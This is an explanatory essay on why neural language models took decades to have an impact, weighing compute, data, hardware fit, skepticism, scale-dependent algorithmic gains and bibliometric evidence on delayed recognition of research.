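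Computers in the 1970s could have run a Transformer, but only one too small to be useful. GPT-3 has over 140 million times as many weights as that. AppleInsider's *A PowerBook G4 is barely fast enough* reports that a 2005 laptop can run a modern language model slowly, but running a finished model takes far less computation than training one.

For models of a useful size there are only calculations. The blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2 took about 10^21 operations. The fastest computer of 2005, BlueGene/L, could perform 2.8 × 10^14 per second:

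10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

This assumes that the machine would have run at its theoretical maximum. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes 25% of the maximum in its estimates for a 2012 supercomputer. At that rate, BlueGene/L would have needed over five months, which is slow but possible. The machine cost $290 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

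Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* similarly estimates that a laboratory in 2012 could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months with 16 million of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, at a cost of about $5 billion. The estimate covers only the cards, and some of the simulation's inputs are guesses.

MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for 70 years. It calculated what the computation for a current frontier model, about 10^26 operations, would cost in present-day dollars on hardware from different years. On ENIAC in 1946, it would have cost $9 billion trillion, about 70 million times the world's annual output. The cost falls to $12 billion in 2012 and $105 million in 2026. The argument is convincing for most of the 20th century. By 2012, however, a government or a very large company could have afforded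 the computation, so hardware no longer ruled out such a model.

At about the same time, people started to spend far more on training. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved, and about every six months afterwards. At those rates, it grew about 18-fold from 2003 to 2010 and about a million-fold from 2010 to 2020. Most of the gap between the 2003 news model and GPT-3 therefore opened after 2010, when training compute grew much faster than chips improved.

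### Was it the data?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, argued in his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data mattered more than algorithms. He compared the age of the algorithm with the age of the dataset in six well-known AI successes.

| Success | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1994: speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 |
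| 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web, 0 |
| 2011: Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere, 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet labels images | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet, 4 |
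| 2015: DeepMind's program plays Atari games | Q-learning, 23 | A collection of over 50 games, 2 |

The average gap was 18.2 years (109 / 6) for the six algorithms and 2.7 years (16 / 6) for the six datasets. Wissner-Gross suggests that key algorithms often lie unused in the literature until someone produces the right data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a stronger claim about language models, attributing all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data.

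The arithmetic is right, but the dates are open to question. Wissner-Gross counts an algorithm from its first publication, yet he counts Watson's documents from an update the year before Watson won. Counting from Wikipedia's opening in 2001 would make that dataset about ten years old. GoogLeNet was also more than a network from 1989, and if its method is dated from AlexNet, it was two years old instead of 25. With both changes, the average age becomes 14.3 years for the algorithms and 4.2 years for the datasets, so the gap is smaller but remains. The Atari case also fits the argument badly, because the program produced its own training data by playing the games.

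These ages are better established than the inference that data was the bottleneck. Wissner-Gross chose only successes, and a list of large datasets that led nowhere might look very different. Researchers also tend to build a dataset when they believe programs are nearly ready for it and computers can store it, so we would expect a short wait afterwards even if data was never the bottleneck. One could use the same method to argue that hardware was the constraint. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, relied on a language for programming graphics chips that Nvidia had first developed only three years earlier.

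Wissner-Gross also predicted that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long compositions, complete standardized exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years, given the right training data. Language models have since done all three, but they used the Transformer, which appeared the year after his essay, and far more computation than anyone was using in 2016.

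The text needed for language models was available early. Google's n-gram tables of 2007 drew on up to two trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes this as comparable to the training data of modern large language models. GPT-3 processed only about 300 billion words and word fragments. Outside Google, Schwenk and Gauvain already had more newspaper text in 2005 than they could train on.

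One of dynomight's readers doubts that anyone could have assembled GPT-2's training text in 2005. It consisted of over eight million documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved of, and Reddit only opened that year. Well-filtered text may therefore have been scarcer than raw text at the time.

*Introducing talkie* describes a recent language model with 13 billion weights that was trained only on text up to 1930. Given examples of computer programs in its prompt, it can occasionally write a correct one. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encodes a simple cipher into one that decodes it. Its correct programs are all trivial, but its training text contained nothing about computers. Text from 1930 and earlier was thus enough to train a model that can learn some things from examples, once somebody had digitized it. MIT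 FutureTech points out that large-scale digitization depends on cheap computers and on AI that can recognize printed characters.

A lack of data did hold back some applications. Saphra and colleagues recall that Google's statistical translator initially worked only between Arabic and English, and machine translation remains impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because there is too little text to learn from. Instruction tuning, the last step towards ChatGPT, also needed new human answers and rankings, so Wissner-Gross and Freethink have a good case that data was the missing piece for that step.

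### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Ideas that suit the hardware and software badly can look like failures for decades. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others had to rediscover several of his concepts a century later, when they had vacuum tubes.

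Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change, and had combined it with convolutional networks for images. Deep networks took about three more decades to become widely accepted, and Hooker blames this largely on the wrong hardware. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which takes a huge number of simple operations that could all run at once. The processor therefore spends much of its time waiting for data. Bengio and colleagues ran into this limit in 2003.

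Engineers tried to build machines better suited to neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. The Connection Machine of 1985 had many processors working in parallel, but Hooker says it favoured programs that manipulate logical statements, then the dominant approach to AI. Its maker went bankrupt. Specialized neural chips never found enough customers to pay for repeated redesigns. Software was also an obstacle, because AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which were designed for logic and symbols and made neural networks awkward to write.

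Graphics chips solved the problem, though they were developed for video games. Games had created a mass market for these chips, which perform many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, Coates and colleagues did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

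*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) estimates that moving to graphics chips gave a total improvement of about 35 times. By one measure it cites, ordinary improvements in hardware since the 1960s had already given a gain of about 50,000 times. At one doubling every 20 months, hardware would take about eight and a half years to improve 35-fold. So with ideal chips in 1990, researchers would have had about as much computing power as they actually had in the late 1990s. That would have helped them, but it would not have been enough for AlexNet or a large language model. Jeff Dean of Google writes in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that some researchers, himself included, trained neural networks on parallel machines around 1990, but that computers needed two more decades of general improvement before large networks could handle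 realistic problems.

This calculation covers the switch to graphics chips but not what followed. According to Saphra and colleagues, manufacturers were turning to parallel designs because the older way of making processors faster was reaching its limits. A field that had stayed with ordinary processors would have fallen further behind every year.

The hardware lottery may better explain why one neural design won than why all of them took so long to have an impact. The Transformer suits graphics chips better than a recurrent network does because it doesn't have to read a training text in order. Hooker suggests that the capsule network, an image-recognition design, may have lost out because of hardware. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips that specialize in multiplying tables of numbers. She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded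 on different hardware, so nobody knows how many good designs have failed for this reason.

The hardware explanation is not just hindsight, because people gave it before neural networks had their impact. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s arguing that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. In 1990, in a passage that MIT FutureTech quotes, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that "speed limitations" kept simulated networks relatively small.

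### Disbelief and money

Many researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes about two decades of low interest and funding after early setbacks, before backpropagation revived the field in the 1980s. Dean recalls that most of the AI community turned away from neural networks again after the excitement of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Merity writes that people derided the phrase "neural network" for decades.

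Good results did not always persuade skeptics of neural networks. In a talk, LeCun (2006) reported that a convolutional network had an error rate of 5.8% on a set of stereo images, compared with 11.6% for a support vector machine, a more fashionable method at the time. Yet around 2012, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. These three were prominent advocates of neural networks, not neutral observers, but the incident they describe is specific. The reason they report indicates that the reviewers wanted systems that people had designed by hand and could explain.

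Something similar happened in translation. Schwenk and colleagues built a translator around Bengio's model in 2006. Saphra and colleagues say the idea only began to catch on in 2014, when Devlin and colleagues returned to it and won a best-paper award. Graphics chips became much more powerful and easier to program in those eight years, so attitudes account for only part of the delay.

In language modelling, the pessimism went beyond neural networks. Goodman had found the neural results promising, but he argued in 2001 that meaningful, practical reductions in speech recognition errors were "hopeless". One section of his paper is titled "Abandon hope, ye who enter here", as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) reports. He advised graduate students considering the field to read his warning first. His reasons were sensible, since most improvements on the trigram needed much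 more memory and usually much more time, and researchers made their methods look good by comparing them with a weak baseline.

Lack of computing power caused some of the disbelief in deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that nobody had published results for really big plain networks partly because deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones. Deep networks were difficult to train, but they also needed much more training than ordinary computers could provide in a reasonable time, so researchers could easily mistake slow learning for failure.

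According to dynomight, cheaper computers started a feedback loop in which people ran more experiments, the results attracted researchers and money, and these produced better ideas and results. This also helps explain why nobody trained a GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, engineers understood the physics and knew what success would look like. In 2000, by contrast, no one knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or what such a model could do, so it would have been strange to spend months of the machine's time on training one.

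### Which explanation fits language models?

The evidence points to different shortages at different times.

| Evidence | What it supports for language models |
|---|---|
| Sun and Iyyer's rebuilt 2003 model | New ideas were necessary, since size alone gave about a quarter of the improvement |
| The digit readers of Karpathy and Cireşan and colleagues | Ideas and computing power could each help separately, but only indirect evidence for language |
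| The PDP-11 Transformer | Computing power, since the idea ran but only at a useless size |
| The BlueGene/L and 2012 estimates | Ideas and a reason to spend, since the hardware existed |
| The six successes in Edge's essay | Little about raw text, which was plentiful by 2007; more about the human examples for instruction tuning |
| Hooker's hardware lottery | Computing power of the right kind, worth perhaps nine years |
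| The translator of 2006 | Disbelief, for part of eight years |

In the early years, the main missing piece was computing power. Judging by Sun and Iyyer's training settings, their 16-layer model needed roughly 10^18 operations, which would have taken Bengio and colleagues' 40 processors about 14 years at the speed they achieved. Even if Bengio and colleagues had known all the later techniques, they could not have trained this model in a reasonable time, and a smaller version would have shown only part of the benefit.

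But BlueGene/L could in theory have trained the same model in about an hour in 2005. From then on, the obstacle was the price of computing power, which held back language models mostly by slowing the search for ideas. MIT FutureTech argues that with more computing power, researchers would have found the remaining algorithms sooner. The dates are consistent with this, since Adam, residual connections and the Transformer all appeared within about five years of AlexNet, when many more people could afford to train deep networks. But the dates don't prove it, because AlexNet's success also brought in talent and money.

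Given the hardware available, a model like GPT-2 could therefore have been built around 2005 at the earliest. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and researchers spent most of those 14 years finding out how to build such a model and that it was worth building.

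## Why can a method's advantage stay hidden until it is run at large scale?

In 2003, the published results could have misled someone deciding whether to build a much bigger neural language model. Bengio and colleagues' network beat the best n-gram model by much less on the larger of their two training texts. If we draw a straight line through the two results, with the amount of text on a logarithmic scale, the network's lead falls to zero at about 75 million words. Two results are a poor basis for a forecast, but nothing in them suggested that the lead would grow. Researchers now fit curves to many training runs of different sizes, and these curves show how a small test can mislead.

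### When two scaling laws cross

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. Its usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, since nobody can predict every next word of real text. A sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 11% if the exponent is 0.05 and by 15% if it is 0.07.

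Suppose a new method has a larger exponent than the old one (a2 > a1) but also a larger A, so that it starts out worse. If both methods learn from the same text, E is the same for both and drops out. They are level when

A1 × C^(−a1) = A2 × C^(−a2)

Rearranging gives C^(a2 − a1) = A2/A1, so the new method overtakes the old one at

C* = (A2/A1)^(1/(a2 − a1))

If the exponents are 0.05 and 0.07 and A2 is 2.5 times A1, then C* = 2.5^50, or about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly 1/4,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3, but far more than most researchers could have used for a test before the 2010s.

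A compute-equivalent gain expresses the difference between two methods as a multiple: how many times less compute the new one needs to match the old one's performance. With C as the compute spent on the new method, the formulas above give

gain = (C / C*)^((a2 − a1)/a1)

In the example, the gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4. At 10^17 FLOP the gain is 0.07, so the old method gets the same result with a fourteenth of the compute. A researcher who tested the new method at that size would probably drop it. At 10^23 FLOP the new method is 17 times as efficient as the old one.

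The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents because their difference is in the denominator. If the gap is 0.019 instead of 0.020, C* rises elevenfold, to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. This exaggerates the sensitivity, though, because it holds A2/A1 fixed, and A describes the loss at one FLOP of compute, where nobody has ever trained anything. A researcher would have measured both methods at, say, 10^17 FLOP and drawn the curves through those results. The same change in the gap then moves the crossing by only 40%. But if the true gap is half the estimated one, the crossing moves almost 800-fold, to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. With small models, it is hard to measure a gap of 0.02 to within a factor of two.

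### Transformers against LSTMs

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from a later revision of that paper.

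One study began with ablations, which means removing one improvement at a time to see how much worse the system gets. It used a Transformer with only 3.6 million weights and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 after each change.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a type of unit with a gate | GELU, a simpler unit | 1.17 |
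| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | Schedule of the first Transformer | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older activation functions, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. The advantage was 1.33 times based on their fitted curves and 2.7 times based on a comparison of individual runs. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

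Replacing the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, with a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain at the same loss. Published estimates for three changes the experiments did not cover (better text, better ways of splitting text into units, and the mixture-of-experts design) raise the total to about 76-fold. That is still nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained.

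To test whether the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, modern Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million were trained on the same web text. Scaling laws fitted to the best results at each amount of compute had an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. A retro Transformer, without the later refinements, had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements hardly changed how performance scales with compute.

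Putting their fitted coefficients into the crossing formula gives

C* = (86.2 / 39.7)^(1/0.026) ≈ 10^13 FLOP

This is below anything they measured, and several hundred times less than Bengio and colleagues used for their news model in 2003. The Transformer was therefore ahead throughout the range they tested, but small tests understated its lead.

The last step was to extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute differently between model size and the amount of text contributes another factor of 3.7. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into bigger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model.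 The two rules are about equally efficient at 10^20 FLOP, but above that the older one wastes steadily more compute. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture of experts. The product is about 3,360, still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

### Progress relative to which method?

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. A laboratory might adopt the new method from the worked example, then quadruple its compute every year without inventing anything more. Its algorithms would seem to improve by 74% a year relative to the old method, since 4^0.4 is 1.74, but not at all relative to the new one.

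Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each word, which saves computation. The gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary ("dense") Transformer.

That zero follows from their assumption that mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale, which is probably wrong. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the gain rises with compute, reaching a factor of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. As a check, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion weights at a time, and it performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion weights trained on the same trillion words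 and word fragments. Using a gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the total of 3,360 to nearly 12,000, although this would apply a 2025 design to 2023. The general argument still holds, because a different reference method would still give a different rate.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress ignore this dependence on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability, assumes in its main estimate that gains are equal at all scales of compute. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a similar simplification. This assumption can make a large difference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures based on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical growth in compute, but 155-fold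 at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

### How far can the curves be extended?

Anson Ho, whose estimate Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain, replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He finds their argument for scale dependence persuasive but describes their method as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 1/6,000 as many weights as GPT-3. By the published settings, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP. The fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until nearly 10^18 FLOP, so even the factor of 29 relies on extrapolating beyond the data.

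Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the exponents. Making the gap 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficients fixed, as in the harsher test above, gives totals from 17 to over two million. Their first version also implied that efficiency grew 2.23-fold a year, while the revised one implies 2.1-fold, a small correction that halves the total over eleven years.

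The LSTM may also have been tuned less well. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best step size for each type of network, dropped a standard technique that was hurting the LSTM, and checked that two layers were worse than one. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. As a warning, they note that people long believed plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

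One of their settings looks particularly unfavourable to the LSTM. Its training signal went back only 32 word fragments, while the Transformer could use up to 128. But 128 is still very short for a Transformer. One of its main strengths is using distant words, so longer passages could have increased its lead. Two earlier groups also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, one with text and one with speech. The direction of the result is therefore fairly reliable, though the factor of 352 is doubtful.

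The figure of 22,000 is also uncertain. It rests on an estimate of annual progress, which Ho now puts at threefold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. At 1.5 a year, eleven years of progress come to less than 100, and the small-scale results would account for nearly all of it. Parker Whitfill also points out that the statistical method treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time, which could make the estimated growth rate much too high or much too low. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Because the figure is so uncertain, coming within a factor of 6.5 of it is not a demanding test of the extrapolation.

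### Better algorithms or better data?

All of these experiments trained models on the same web text and measured how well they predicted more of it, so they could not detect progress from better training text. Gundlach and colleagues judged from other studies that most historical web collections differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but considered the figure too uncertain to include in their total.

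Others think data explains more of the progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues this even for some apparent breakthroughs in algorithms. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, began to work well for language models partly because earlier training had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. Millidge credits that ability partly to data. Ho adds that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

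In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better training data with those from better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public text collection, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a set of web pages similar to its training data. They trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one text would favour models trained on similar text. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

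Patel and Han describe data and recipe gains as mostly independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The gains are less independent when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times gives 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying separate gains also overestimated the joint gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

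The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Patel and Han started in 2019, when everyone at the frontier was already using Transformers, and they chose the best balance of model size and text for every combination. Their comparison therefore excluded both of the large scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Both studies tested refinements to the Transformer and found small gains in small models. Together, they suggest that since 2019, at modest scale, better text has helped more than better methods, and that the move to the Transformer was a much bigger change in method than anything after it.

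Patel and Han acknowledge that the effects at the frontier are harder to determine. Some of the recipes' changes keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs don't need. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. In their tests, the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, did much worse than the small 2019 set. They expect the Pile to do better eventually, because the small set would run out.

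### When small tests pick the wrong method

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides experimental evidence for that suspicion. The researchers applied five common quality filters to a sample of about 670 million word fragments from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six versions when training used little compute, but the best for models with at least 330 million weights and enough training. Large models could even benefit from extra documents with their words in random order.

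The larger the collection, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison for samples of up to 10 billion fragments, using the unfiltered text and one of the filters. They then extended the trend to a collection of 240 trillion fragments and put the crossing near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. That collection is 24,000 times the size of their biggest sample, so the exact estimate is unreliable. But if it is even roughly right, filtering is the correct choice today and will keep looking correct in every affordable experiment until training runs approach that scale.

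Small experiments can therefore needlessly prolong technical dormancy by making a method that wins at scale look weak or ordinary. They can also favour methods that lose at scale, so a forecaster who collects promising small results will pick up many of these. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Epoch AI reports.

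It can be hard to tell whether an optimizer's advantage will last at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimizers. The best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continued, they would soon have no advantage. But the decline may have been a tuning problem. Later work cited in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon, one of the new optimizers, keeps an advantage of about 40% across scales if its settings change correctly as the model grows.

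Chen and colleagues report an advantage that grows with compute. Most researchers believe that changes to a network's design usually affect only A, not the exponent. Chen and colleagues made a Transformer deeper partway through training and tuned the settings separately for each design they compared. The growing model's gain over a standard one was 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. The second figure comes from a run with eight times the compute of any they had used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction. That extrapolation is much shorter and better checked than the one from LSTMs to 2023. They think earlier studies of similar designs may have missed the effect because they did not tune each design as it scaled.

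The obvious remedy is to test every idea at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves with scale. Academic researchers often can't afford to, and *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that academic evaluations are often limited to a single small comparison. It proposes a standard set of five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, followed by a longer run with a billion weights. The crossing in the worked example, at 8 × 10^19 FLOP, would fall just inside that range. The cheapest version of the test trains each new design with the model size, amount of text and step size that suit the established one. This is reasonable for a minor change, but it gives an unfamiliar design the same handicap that the LSTM may have had.

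## How common are long gaps, and are they getting shorter?

Neural language models are a single case and may be an exception, so estimating how often good ideas take years to have an impact requires a larger sample. The largest samples come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, where researchers have searched tens of millions of papers for ones that few people cited at first and many cited later.

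### Sleeping beauties in science

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave such papers their name and used three criteria to find them:

- Depth of sleep: the paper receives at most one citation a year on average (a deep sleep), or between one and two (a less deep one).
- Length of sleep: how long this goes on, which he varied from five to ten years.
- Awakening intensity: how many citations the paper receives in the next four years.

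He applied them to a database of about 20 million papers. Of roughly a million papers from 1988, only 48 slept deeply for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. With looser thresholds, he found between 100 and 1,000 sleeping beauties a year. That is 0.01% to 0.1% of papers, and the 0.01% rate that people quote from his study is the low end.

The choice of threshold makes a big difference. Van Raan fitted a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N, in which s is the length of the sleep, c_s the citations during it and c_w the citations afterwards:

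N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Doubling the required length of sleep cuts the number of papers 6.5-fold. Doubling the required citations afterwards cuts it almost 100-fold.

His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski came across the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

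Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, examined 450,000 papers from 1980. They looked for papers with few citations in the first five years and many, usually at least 50, in the next 15. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, and concluded that other researchers cite nearly all significant work within three to five years. One of the 60 explained why the semiconductor gallium nitride glows yellow. It had two citations up to 1992 and 20 to 30 a year from 1996, after engineers started making bright blue LEDs from the material.

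Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did without thresholds. They gave each of 22 million papers a score, the beauty coefficient, which compares its citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t from 0 to t_m

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, t_m is the peak year and ℓ_t is the height of the line. Suppose a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The line runs through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the paper falls short of it by 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. Each nonzero shortfall is divided by 1, so B = 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15. If the paper had two citations in each of the three middle years, the shortfalls would be smaller and each would be divided by 2, so B would be 4.5. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0, as does one that peaks in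 its first year.

A 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to surge in 2002. The second-highest score went to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which later became useful for making graphene. The remaining scores fall continuously to zero, so no natural cutoff separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers.

*Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, concludes from this that sleeping beauties make up at least 1% of papers, 100 times van Raan's figure of 0.01%. But the top 1% of papers in the study starts at a score of about 33, which a paper can reach with no citations for twelve years and six in the next. That rise is too small to count as much of an awakening. Dramatic cases are rare by any of these measures.

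Long gaps are rare, even among papers that went unnoticed at first. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which uses different thresholds, puts the chance of late recognition at about one in a thousand for medical papers with few or no early citations. Van Raan told the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting".

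### What citations miss

Citations measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper, not how much people use the technique it describes. Judged by citations, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarize many variables in a few, seems to have been largely ignored until 2002. But as Works in Progress points out, the technique was in every basic statistics course by then, and its users didn't cite Pearson. Fisher's exact test and the Monte Carlo method have similar histories.

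People who apply research can also notice a paper before scientists do. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) examined 99 papers that were recognized late and cited by at least one patent. For 69 of them, the first patent citation came before the awakening.

The name given to an idea can affect how much attention it gets. Eugene Garfield, who co-wrote *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other researchers cited that paper only ten times in 25 years. Interest in the subject revived after van Raan gave it a more memorable name, in a paper that did not cite Garfield's.

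Neural language models would probably not show up in a search for sleeping beauties, because speech researchers used them from the start. Van Raan excludes papers that attract early citations and many more later, calling them "classics". A low rate of delayed recognition therefore doesn't rule out long technical dormancy, because specialists can cite and improve a technique for years before it becomes the best practical choice for anything.

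### From papers to patents and products

Patents have to list relevant earlier work, including scientific papers, so they give a rough idea of when a finding reaches inventors. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) covers 23,432 papers on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Patents cited these papers 10.5 years after publication on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. Science Business's *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) describes a European Research Council report that found an average of only 3.7 years for research the council had funded.

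Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, looked at products rather than patents, asking 76 large American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. About a tenth of these would have come at least a year later without recent academic research, and the average lag from the research to the market was about seven years. Mansfield counted only research from the 15 years before a product's launch, which rules out very long lags, but an earlier study without that limit had found an average of 7.2 years. More importantly, if a product depended on several findings, he counted from the last one. His average therefore leaves out any time between the earlier findings and the last, which makes it a poor measure of technical dormancy.

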